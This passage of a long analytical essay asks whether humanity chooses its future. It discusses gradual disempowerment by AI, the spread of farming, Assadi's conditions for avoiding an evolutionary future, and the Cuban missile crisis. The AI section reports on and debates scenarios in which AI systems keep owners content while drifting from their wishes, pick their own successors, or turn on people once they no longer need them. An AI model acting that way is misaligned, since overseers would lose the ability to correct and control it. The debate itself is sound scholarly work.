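The directors may not notice when this happens, because the cost also depends on their rivals. If every cement maker still sent people to negotiate, the company could cheaply bring back its own negotiators, but once the rest of the industry has switched, bringing them back would lose it most of its customers. A board can therefore lose control without deciding anything, because its rivals have switched. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of the same trap for whole economies, in which companies need still more AI just to keep up once AI sets the pace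 of business.

On the replacement question, other directors facing the same rivals would probably have agreed to the same handovers. If they had refused, a competitor would have taken the company's customers, perhaps within a few years, and they could have held out only until its savings ran out. All three answers favour selection, but only because the story assumes that automation is always profitable and that nobody can restrain the competitor.

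### Why a loyal AI would fail its shareholders

Christiano questioned a different assumption in the discussion of Critch's post. He asked why an AI that runs a company would ever act against the shareholders if it was aligned with them. He argued that it could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and then spend the proceeds on whatever the shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

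Critch's answer was about the fourth handover. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. Then they find that the meetings make the company uncompetitive, so they tell the AI to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop delegating in this way, but the boards can't reach an agreement. On this view the AI obeys its instructions, and the failure is in the bargaining between companies.

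Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. The two were partly using the word differently, since Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. They also disagreed about how much a company loses by serving people. Christiano thought it loses very little, giving the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, this person's fortune grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, while the average fortune grows 10,000-fold. Competition therefore reduces their share of the world's wealth by roughly a third but does not eliminate them. Christiano's own quick estimate of the reduction was a half.

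Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny but expected larger advantages early on. A business culture that cares only about growth could gain on its rivals through many steps, each too small to alarm a regulator. The argument depends on the size of this advantage, which neither of them had measured. In 2021 Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through such a race between cultures at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI power. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which he put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50%.

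The AI researcher Tom Davidson raised a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that if AI ends wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people, and their AIs can invest it for them. Most people might lose influence, but a small elite would keep theirs. Davidson guessed that a world where alignment works and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

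Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Government AIs might likewise serve the institution instead of the officials who nominally run it. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost the throne in another revolt. Later kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to those who resisted. The British monarchy shows that an office can survive after losing its power, but that loss involved several deciding moments.

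Another commenter defended the economic part of the argument by comparing a worker with a pensioner. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single failure of property rights could be fatal.

### Domestication or natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich raise a separate objection to Hendrycks's argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AIs vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates. But dogs do too, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. They argue that the traits selection favours depend on who controls reproduction. GPT-4's successor came from its developers, not from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers decide what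 to train, release and withdraw, and they have reasons to reject a model that deceives its users.

Competition between developers doesn't have to undermine this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with a bad record. Pan Am's security failures, exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, because an army could breed AIs for lethality just as some breeders select dogs for aggression. They would share Hendrycks's fears if AIs began to copy themselves without supervision.

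This is a good reason to doubt that competition will automatically produce selfish AIs. It is a much weaker objection to gradual disempowerment, in which competition selects among companies and an obedient AI replaces a manager just as thoroughly as a scheming one. The human breeders might also give up control of AI reproduction, as happens in the cement company's fifth handover, when the AI picks its own replacement.

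*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns the comparison around. Very unequal partners can live together for a long time, as people and their livestock do, but with advanced AI, people would be the livestock. In the paper's formal model, cooperation ends once AI neither needs people nor cares about them. Institutions can protect people only while

dependence on people + cost of conflict > share of resources that people need,

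where the left side measures what AI would lose by turning on them. Each handover reduces AI's dependence, so the cost of conflict has to provide more and more of the protection. The result also requires AI to want the resources that people use, and the paper concedes that its premise of insatiable goals could be false. An AI with modest goals in a very rich economy might leave people alone.

### Whether laws, owners and voters can stop it

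Elections and shareholder meetings continue in all of these scenarios. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies through which AI agents could act and own assets, leaves most protection against disempowerment to politics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several laws, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs can own. But they expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind. The most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least influence. In the third version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

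*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a cause inside government. Public outrage shifts from one issue to another and makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI. With less practice, people become worse at judging policy, which seems to justify further delegation. They still have the vote but can no longer use it to much effect.

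Davidson is more hopeful about coordination. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could tell them where they are heading. A slow process also gives people time to study it and respond. Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side by imagining a world with about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs. In this world, leaders come to believe ideologies that justify what they are doing. One country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code, and the other country refuses because the inspector might pass on its secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, but still thought that cultural changes of this size were unlikely.

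One of the paper's authors gave a simpler reason why leaders might not cooperate. They could knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it likes. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, because anyone who refuses may lose power before they can benefit from waiting.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also push back, as when workers organise or voters turn against a technology. They can do this before the harm arrives, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will soon make people powerless could cause a political upheaval long before AI is able to make them powerless. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden breaks, where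 Kulveit and colleagues describe a steady decline.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect it to weaken as companies need fewer workers and AI helps the police predict unrest. They give no estimate of how quickly this would happen compared with the growth of public anger. The order matters because voters have leverage while the economy still needs their work. A law they win during that time might change what competition rewards for decades, while the same law won twenty years later might depend on the goodwill of a government that can manage without them. Even if competition drives most of the process, early political choices could therefore have lasting effects.

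### What would count against the account

A scenario without a deciding moment is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the loss of control is still under way. It is also hard to measure. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), even researchers who consider only military AI still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

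Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. *Memetic Capture* (2026) offers an index of human influence over culture that covers who produces culture, who selects what audiences see, how much social time people spend with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. A selection decision counts as human only if a person can overrule the algorithm and people in that role do so often enough. This standard could understate the influence of an editor who rarely overrules a good algorithm and overstate that of an editor who keeps changing trivial details.

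For a single person who takes advice from an AI, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment at time t as

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)].

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without the adviser, and E[V(t)] is what they can now expect. The index measures both against the person's original goals, so an adviser can't improve its score by changing what the person wants. Someone who could have saved £100,000 alone and now expects £130,000 has an index of −£30,000. This counts as a gain, even though they might be unable to manage their money if the adviser disappeared.

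*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with this second problem by counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic way to get it back. By this definition, a company that delegates everything but could return to human management within a year has not lost control. Figures for delegation alone, such as those for coding agents, therefore can't confirm the account, because Davidson's optimistic future contains just as much delegation.

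The account predicts that institutions will serve people less well as they need less of their work, and this could be checked long before the end of the scenario. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30% in several democracies, their governments should be less responsive to ordinary voters than governments that still depend on taxes from wages. If no such difference appeared after three or four elections, the central claim about implicit control would be in doubt. This test can't start yet, since most firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment.

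The account can be tested earlier by watching companies and countries that take decisions back from AI. If the account is right, they will lose ground to those that don't, or will soon hand the decisions over again. A single exception might be due to luck or weak competition. But if many companies in competitive industries restored human control and kept their market share for ten years, the selection pressure would be too weak to produce the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

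## The spread of farming: did anyone choose it?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future that nobody chooses. Assadi argues that humanity has already gone through a change that nobody chose, when farming replaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere.

A field of crops yields more food than the same area of wild land, so farmers could feed more people on it. As their numbers grew they needed more land, and when they fought foragers for it, the larger group tended to win. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. This happened even though early farmers were often worse fed and sicker than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the choice for humanity or could have made it with Stone Age technology.

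Farmers' advantage in population growth may have been too small for anyone to notice. If farmers outgrow foragers by only 0.46% a year, their share of a region's population rises from 1% to 99% in 2,000 years. That is about 12% per generation, which might make one village slightly larger than its neighbour. The change is also hard to undo. If a valley feeds 500 farmers but could feed only 50 foragers, most of the farmers' grandchildren can't go back to foraging, even if they would all prefer to.

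### Were early farmers less healthy?

Diamond's best-known evidence comes from Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists dug up about 800 skeletons from before and after local people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. The farmers had nearly 50% more defects in their tooth enamel, a sign of malnutrition in childhood. A bone condition linked to anaemia was four times as common, and bone lesions from infection were three times as common. Estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

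The last figure is the least reliable. Archaeologists estimate life expectancy from the ages of the dead, and a growing population buries more infants because it has more births. Lesions are ambiguous too. Bone takes time to react to disease, so people who died quickly may have left healthier-looking skeletons than those who survived for years. James Wood and colleagues named this problem the osteological paradox in 1992.

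*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak et al., 2022) instead compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their long bones, with the heights predicted from their genes. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Adjusting for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, which was no longer statistically significant. On balance the evidence still points to worse health among early farmers, but Dickson Mounds may be an extreme case.

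Worse health also doesn't prove that people would have refused to farm. Parents might accept more illness in return for stored grain in winter or more surviving children. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi noted that no early farmer left memoirs and acknowledged that farming might have been the better life. If so, people would have ended up with a life they liked without anyone having chosen the change.

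### Did farmers replace foragers or convert them?

Assadi relies partly on a 1991 study by Sokal and colleagues, who inferred from the genes of living Europeans that farmers themselves had moved across the continent. Researchers can now test this with ancient DNA, and the results vary by region.

Brace and colleagues (2019), in *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, compared 6 foragers with 67 people from the farming period that followed. The farmers descended overwhelmingly from migrants from the continent, with little added ancestry from Britain's foragers. In central Anatolia, by contrast, Feldman and colleagues (2019) found that roughly 80% to 90% of early farmers' ancestry came from a population like the local foragers. This suggests that people there took up farming themselves, though the estimate depends heavily on a single forager who lived about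 15,000 years ago.

DNA shows who left descendants but not why. Foragers in Britain may have lost their land in fights, caught new diseases or simply been few in number. *Carneiro and the Archaeology of War*, a comment by a prehistorian, takes mass graves in Central Europe as evidence of frequent warfare among early farmers, probably over good soil. But Scientific American's *10,000-Year-Old Massacre Does Not Bolster Claim That War Is Innate* reports no significant evidence of war in the southern Levant until about 5,500 years ago, even though populations there surged after farming began about 11,000 years ago.

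Assadi's emphasis on fighting therefore fits Central Europe better than the Levant. His broader argument doesn't depend on violence, though. If whoever arrives first keeps the land, competition still favours the people most eager to take it, a point he made about space settlement on the Hear This Idea podcast.

### Communities that refused or gave up

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that farming does not automatically take over once people discover it. Experiments suggest that people can fully domesticate wild cereals in 200 years or less, but in the Fertile Crescent the process took about 3,000. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that people there grew some crops for a very long time without organizing their lives around farming. Indigenous Californians knew of peoples who lived on maize, and some planted tobacco themselves,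 but they kept living on acorns, fish and other wild food.

Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, used dated plant remains to argue that people in Britain started growing cereals around 4000 BC, largely gave them up around 3300 BC and returned to them in earnest only around 1500 BC. In between, they relied mainly on livestock and wild food such as hazelnuts. Stevens and Fuller think a change in climate triggered the move away from cereals, and the population fell at the same time, so people may have had little choice. But the archaeologist Rosie Bishop argued in 2015 that cereal farming continued in Scotland throughout.

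The historian Walter Scheidel objected in 2022 that Graeber and Wengrow give too little weight to the material and demographic pressures behind the long-run trend towards farming and states. Both sides can be right about different periods. A community could refuse to farm for a thousand years, and most of the world could still end up farming, which fits Dafoe's point about scale.

Other premodern societies took unusual paths. *No True Scotland*, an essay on how far the history of technology could have gone differently, gives several examples. Cahokia, a city in what is now Illinois, became the centre of a complex hierarchy without writing. The Khitan, a people from the steppe north of China, ran a dual system of government. Pacific navigators made charts from sticks, and people living near subsistence in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in age and volume to the pyramids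 of Giza.

Excluding such cases because these societies weren't "real" technological civilisations would be circular if civilisation is defined by writing, roads and stone monuments, since every civilisation would then have them by definition. The surviving record is also skewed. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire until they burned down completely. These examples widen the range of technologies that could work for a society, but they are weaker evidence that a society could safely ignore a technology as useful in war or food production as its neighbours' best one.

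Farming gives a clear answer to the substitution question. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen regions after the last Ice Age. If the first farmers in the Levant had given up, others would have started elsewhere, though farming might have reached Europe thousands of years later. Replacing any one village leader probably would not have mattered much either. Refusals to farm could persist for a surprisingly long time. Britain's retreat from cereals lasted about 1,800 years, and many Californians lived on wild food until Spanish colonisation began in 1769.

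### Did war and farming build large states?

Farming made larger populations possible, but it doesn't by itself explain empires. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, and his colleagues have tested whether competition between societies explains them.

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, divided Africa and Eurasia into squares of 100 by 100 km. In their simulation, each farming square starts as an independent state that can attack its neighbours. Some states have institutions that help huge groups cooperate, such as professional bureaucracies. These institutions take resources to maintain and are easily lost, but states that have them win more wars, and the conqueror's institutions may spread to the conquered square. Military technology spreads outwards from the Eurasian steppe, where nomads rode horses,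 and makes each victory more decisive.

The researchers compared the simulation with historical maps of large states from 1500 BC to AD 1500, using 2,647 squares in each of three thousand-year periods, for 7,941 data points. The model explained 65% of the variation in where large states appeared. It explained only 16% when they removed the effect of military technology, and it also fit poorly when they started the technology in random places.

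The test is less decisive than the number of data points suggests, because neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire and don't count as separate evidence. A much simpler statistical model, using only distance from the steppe, elevation and how long people had farmed there, explained 42%. Anything else that spread from the steppe at the right time could produce a similar map. Thomas (2013), a computational social scientist, questioned in a letter to the journal whether the spread of horse-related military technology explains the pattern. After the team replied, he wrote in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* (2014) that they had misunderstood his objections, partly because of the 500-word limit on letters.

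Nine years later, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared many explanations at once in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used data on 373 societies in 35 regions, covering 9600 BC to AD 1900, from Seshat, a databank of world history. They measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. Then they tested which of 17 factors, in more than 100,000 combinations, predicted these measures a century later.

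Iron and cavalry had by far the strongest effect. More sophisticated weapons and armour, more productive farming and a longer time since people adopted farming also helped. Public works, trade, money and belief in punishing gods had no consistent effect. The models were scored on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises extra factors. A gap of 10 points means the worse model has essentially no support, and models that combined farming with factors such as public works and trade scored 23 to 63 points worse.

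Their best model for size is

Scale(t+1) = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale(t) − 0.04 Scale(t)² + 0.10 Agri + 0.00002 AgriLag + 0.16 IronCav,

where t counts centuries, Agri is the yield in tonnes per hectare, AgriLag is the number of years since people began farming, and IronCav is 0 before iron and cavalry arrive and 2 once both have. One extra point of Scale means a society roughly ten times larger. Because of the negative squared term, growth slows until size settles at a level that the other factors set.

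For a society that has farmed for 3,000 years and harvests one tonne per hectare, that level is about 4.6. Doubling the yield raises it to 5.1, or about three times the original size. Iron and cavalry raise it to 6.0, or more than 25 times the original size. The coefficients are rounded, so these results are approximate, but they show why Turchin and colleagues see farming as necessary and war as the main driver. In 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BC, no large state formed before 1500. In the rest, the most common delay was about 2,000 years.

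*Rise of the war machines*, a study of military technology over almost 10,000 years, found that world population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding predicted new military technology, while a state's own size and government played no major role. This is evidence against reverse causation, in which large states invent better weapons. However, that study also used Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity it reviewed did too, so an error in the databank could affect most of them. This is a real concern, because *Nature* retracted a 2019 Seshat paper about gods and complex societies after critics objected to its treatment of missing data.

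*Cereals, Appropriability and Hierarchy* (2020) argues that states grew out of taxable grain, not a larger food supply. A tax collector can seize stored wheat more easily than roots still in the ground, and several regions with productive root crops never developed complex hierarchies. In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson describe a test using hundreds of societies and a family tree of the world's languages. Grain growing predicted states, but irrigated and fertilised farming was as likely to result from a state as to cause one. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (2025), they caution that a causal reading depends on their model's assumptions and that some samples are small.

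Turchin's team had also tested grain and found no reliable effect, so the dispute remains open. It bears on whether anyone chose a world of states. If grain made states possible, rulers deliberately taxed it, but none of them had to intend that world. If war did, even a ruler who disliked empires had to build a strong state or risk being absorbed into someone else's. Whichever explanation is right, societies also shrank and became simpler, though less often than they grew, as *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes.

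### Three ways to prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi uses the case of farming to make a general argument about when people can choose their future. Competition drives the world in an unwanted direction when each group gains from a practice that everyone would rather avoid. He names three conditions that could prevent this.

A world government could ban the practice. No such government has ever existed, but Assadi thinks one could form by agreement or conquest. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15%, and a similar leap could take a country's share from 15% to 95%. He warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside rival to expose its failures.

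With strong multilateral coordination, groups could enforce limits on each other without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated had to take someone else's spot, so the fishermen could police the system themselves. States find this harder because they hide their strength and can't easily commit to keeping promises. Technology might help with both problems, but it can also help cheats. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote deliberately flawed nuclear warhead inspection software that looked sound to expert judges. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

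A strong defensive advantage would let each group ignore its competitors. The foragers of the Andaman Islands had this kind of safety before farmers had ships that could reach them, and some islanders still live as foragers.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

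| Chance of each condition, given that the earlier ones fail | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 50% each | 12.5% |
| 80% each | 0.8% |
| 90% each | 0.1% |
| 10% for world government, 50% for each of the others | 22.5% |

Someone who gives all three the same chance must set it at about 79% to bring the result below 1%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but argues that dismissing the danger requires great confidence about politics and technology in the distant future. The figures also assume that people neither go extinct nor lose control to AI first. A 20% chance that either happens would reduce 12.5% to 10%.

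### Is the outcome certain if all three fail?

In his Hear This Idea interview, Assadi said that he can't see how to avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions. Whether he is right depends partly on how such a future is defined. His paper defines it as one that almost no one would have chosen, but in the interview he said his real concern is whether anyone has the chance to choose. By the interview's definition, his claim is nearly true automatically, since people who can't coordinate, rule or shut out their rivals can't choose together. The paper's definition also requires competition to be powerful enough to override people's wishes and to lead somewhere they dislike. The spread of farming fits the interview's definition well, but it fits the paper's only if foragers would have turned down the farmers' life.

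Competition may also be too weak to decide everything, as the long-lived constitutions and religions in Assadi's own evidence suggest. He quotes John Adams, later the second US president, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. But the modern world isn't a good test of the premise, because treaties provide some coordination and nuclear weapons some defence.

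Assadi also argues that modern experience may make competition look weaker than it will be. Most people today live far above subsistence, so their societies can keep customs that put them at a competitive disadvantage. If economic growth reaches physical limits while the population keeps growing, that surplus could disappear. Digital minds would speed this up, because anyone could copy them cheaply. If technology stops changing, the most competitive practices would also have time to take over, and no later revolution would displace them as industry displaced the old farming societies.

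These arguments apply mainly to the very long run. They also depend on population growth, and Assadi acknowledges research disputing that the most fertile groups must eventually dominate. A few generations of small families would leave far more room for choice than his subsistence scenario allows.

Values might even survive fierce competition. Assadi borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a group could gather resources as ruthlessly as its rivals and spend them on what it cares about once it is safe. Competition would then select for patience without necessarily changing the group's goals. This works only if defenders eventually gain an advantage that makes the group safe, and if the group still has the same goals by then.

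Coordination could also come late. *The Choice Transition* suggests that even highly competitive AI systems would probably still serve some other actors, who could later make agreements that let deliberate choices determine what happens. The probabilities in Assadi's formula therefore have to cover the whole future, not just the next century. He agreed in the interview that anyone using the formula should count only evolutionary futures that can't be reversed.

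That change lowers the minimum. If the failure of all three conditions has only a 50% chance of leading to a permanent evolutionary future, the minimum falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. The actual probability could still be higher, because a world government might have the power to stop a harmful practice but never use it.

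## The Cuban missile crisis: decisions by a few people inside an arms race

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest historical case for a decision-centred account, because a handful of people may have decided in October 1962 whether the United States and the Soviet Union fought a nuclear war. By contrast, no single villager could have stopped the spread of farming. But the people making decisions in 1962 were acting within an arms race that had been running for over a decade.

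### Thirteen days

On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy heard about them two days later and gathered about fifteen advisers, later known as ExComm. They considered doing nothing, protesting through diplomatic channels, approaching Fidel Castro in secret, blockading the island, bombing the missile sites and invading.

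At first Kennedy and many of the others leaned towards bombing. But the public didn't know about the missiles yet, so the group had almost a week to argue. The blockade gained support because it gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down, and Kennedy could still bomb later if it failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, kept recommending a large air strike, but Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October.

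Four days later Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On 27 October he added a demand that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. ExComm had earlier agreed to bomb the responsible battery if this happened, but Kennedy decided against it. Most of his advisers opposed a trade involving Turkey, but he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiters would be gone within months. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles.

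### Would other leaders have done the same?

Historians can rarely check what another person in the same post would have chosen. Kennedy's advisers provide a rough comparison, because they saw the same photographs and many of them wanted a different response. A president who followed the Joint Chiefs would have bombed Cuba. But recommending an attack is easier than ordering one, and some of the advisers might have been more cautious as president. Kennedy himself might have ordered a strike if he had had to decide on the first day.

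An attack would have been more dangerous than its supporters realised. American intelligence analysts thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 42,000, with roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Moscow had told their commander not to use these weapons without permission, but the officers who shot down the U-2 had acted without permission.

Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba depended more on him personally than his decision to withdraw them. He pushed the deployment through despite the doubts of his colleague Anastas Mikoyan, so another Soviet leader might never have ordered it. The rest of the Soviet leadership supported the withdrawal, and anyone in Khrushchev's place would have faced overwhelming American forces around Cuba.

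If either man had chosen war, no other government could have kept the peace by staying calm. In the freight industry, by contrast, a rival can automate if one company refuses.

The settlement also lasted. The United States never invaded Cuba, and in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. But Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because they thought he had been reckless.

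### What happened on submarine B-59

On 27 October American ships and aircraft were also chasing a Soviet submarine, B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. The American crews did not know how close its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came to using it, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to a launch and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*).

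Vadim Orlov, who headed B-59's radio intercept team, gives his account in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. He says that while the submarine was submerged, Savitsky angrily ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo but then controlled himself. According to Orlov, Savitsky decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov.

Ryurik Ketov, commander of another submarine in the same brigade, gave a different account in a 2012 interview. B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when American planes and ships startled Savitsky. He thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the torpedo prepared. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling,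 not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov wasn't on board, and Orlov didn't see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he avoided the main question in his only known public statement, a talk in Moscow in 1997. He described planes flying 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 shells fired near the submarine. He said a commander could have dived by instinct, and then nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at the submarine or around it. He left out his own part and mentioned nuclear weapons only in reference to a newspaper headline. He was angry that the story had come out, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

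On this evidence, Arkhipov probably helped prevent a launch, but it is doubtful that he had a formal veto. The blocked stairway may have mattered as much as he did. Two other submarines in the brigade, B-36 and B-130, also had to surface while American forces pursued them. Neither fired, which suggests that many captains would have held back. Still, the crews of all four submarines had to hold back. If each submarine had an independent 5% chance of firing (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one would fire was 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

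A nuclear torpedo might not have led to general war, since Kennedy would still have had to choose a response. But he would have been choosing after losing a ship to a nuclear weapon, with many of his advisers already in favour of an attack.

### The arms race around them

The American totals below come from declassified government figures, and the Soviet ones are independent researchers' estimates.

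| Year | American nuclear warheads | Soviet nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

The American stockpile grew by about 51% a year in the 1950s, under a Democratic president and then a Republican one. By 1962 the United States had almost eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet soil. Placing medium-range missiles in Cuba was a quick and cheap way to get more within range of America. Khrushchev chose this response, but the imbalance would have put pressure on any Soviet leader to respond somehow.

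The arms race continued after the crisis. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew by about 17% a year from 1962 to 1970 and overtook the American one later in the 1970s. Kennedy and Khrushchev may have prevented a war, but the retreat from Cuba, if anything, gave the Soviet armed forces a better argument for building more missiles.

President Dwight Eisenhower had already given up some control over nuclear weapons because he feared that a sudden attack might kill the president or leave no time to reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he gave senior commanders advance authority to use the weapons, a practice called predelegation. He approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions by late 1959. The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces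 in Europe and the Atlantic.

The commanders could act only in an emergency, such as a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad, and only until they could contact the president or a successor. But the instructions mostly didn't distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet and allied armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with ordinary tanks, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

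Eisenhower knew the risks and tightened the wording several times so that nobody would assume this authority because of an accident or a false report. In 1958 he objected that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that allies would find out and restrict American forces on their territory. In response, Eisenhower kept the instructions secret and allowed only six or seven commanders to read them.

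Eisenhower chose all this deliberately, but his successors' behaviour suggests that the pressure on presidents mattered more than who held the office. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that commanders nevertheless had advance authority during the early 1960s, and that Lyndon Johnson later approved a revised version. Three presidents from two parties accepted the same kind of delegation because they faced the same enemy and the same shortage of time. The cement company's directors stopped reviewing its AI's contracts for a similar reason, although being slow would only have lost them a customer.

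### Three ways to explain the same week

The political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to argue that explanations of foreign policy depend on which model of government the writer has in mind. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) set out three such models, which he later illustrated with a game of chess seen only on a screen. Most viewers would assume that one player is moving the pieces according to a plan, but each set of pieces might belong to a separate organisation that follows its own routine, or several players might bargain over every move.

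Allison's rational policy model treats each government as a single player. In this account, the Soviet Union sent missiles to reduce America's strategic lead, and the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest and safer than an air strike. The explanation is based on choice but leaves little room for individuals, because any sensible president would have chosen the blockade if it was the best move.

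The organisational process model explains government actions by the routines of the organisations involved. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home and barely camouflaged them, which helped American analysts to recognise them. When Kennedy asked about a limited air strike, the Air Force offered a plan with about 500 sorties that also covered airfields and other targets, and it couldn't promise to destroy every missile. The Air Force had also classified the missiles as mobile, so ExComm feared that the Soviets would move them before the bombers arrived. Civilian experts later found that moving them would take days and that a limited strike might have worked. Kennedy had therefore rejected the limited strike partly because of a routine Air Force classification.

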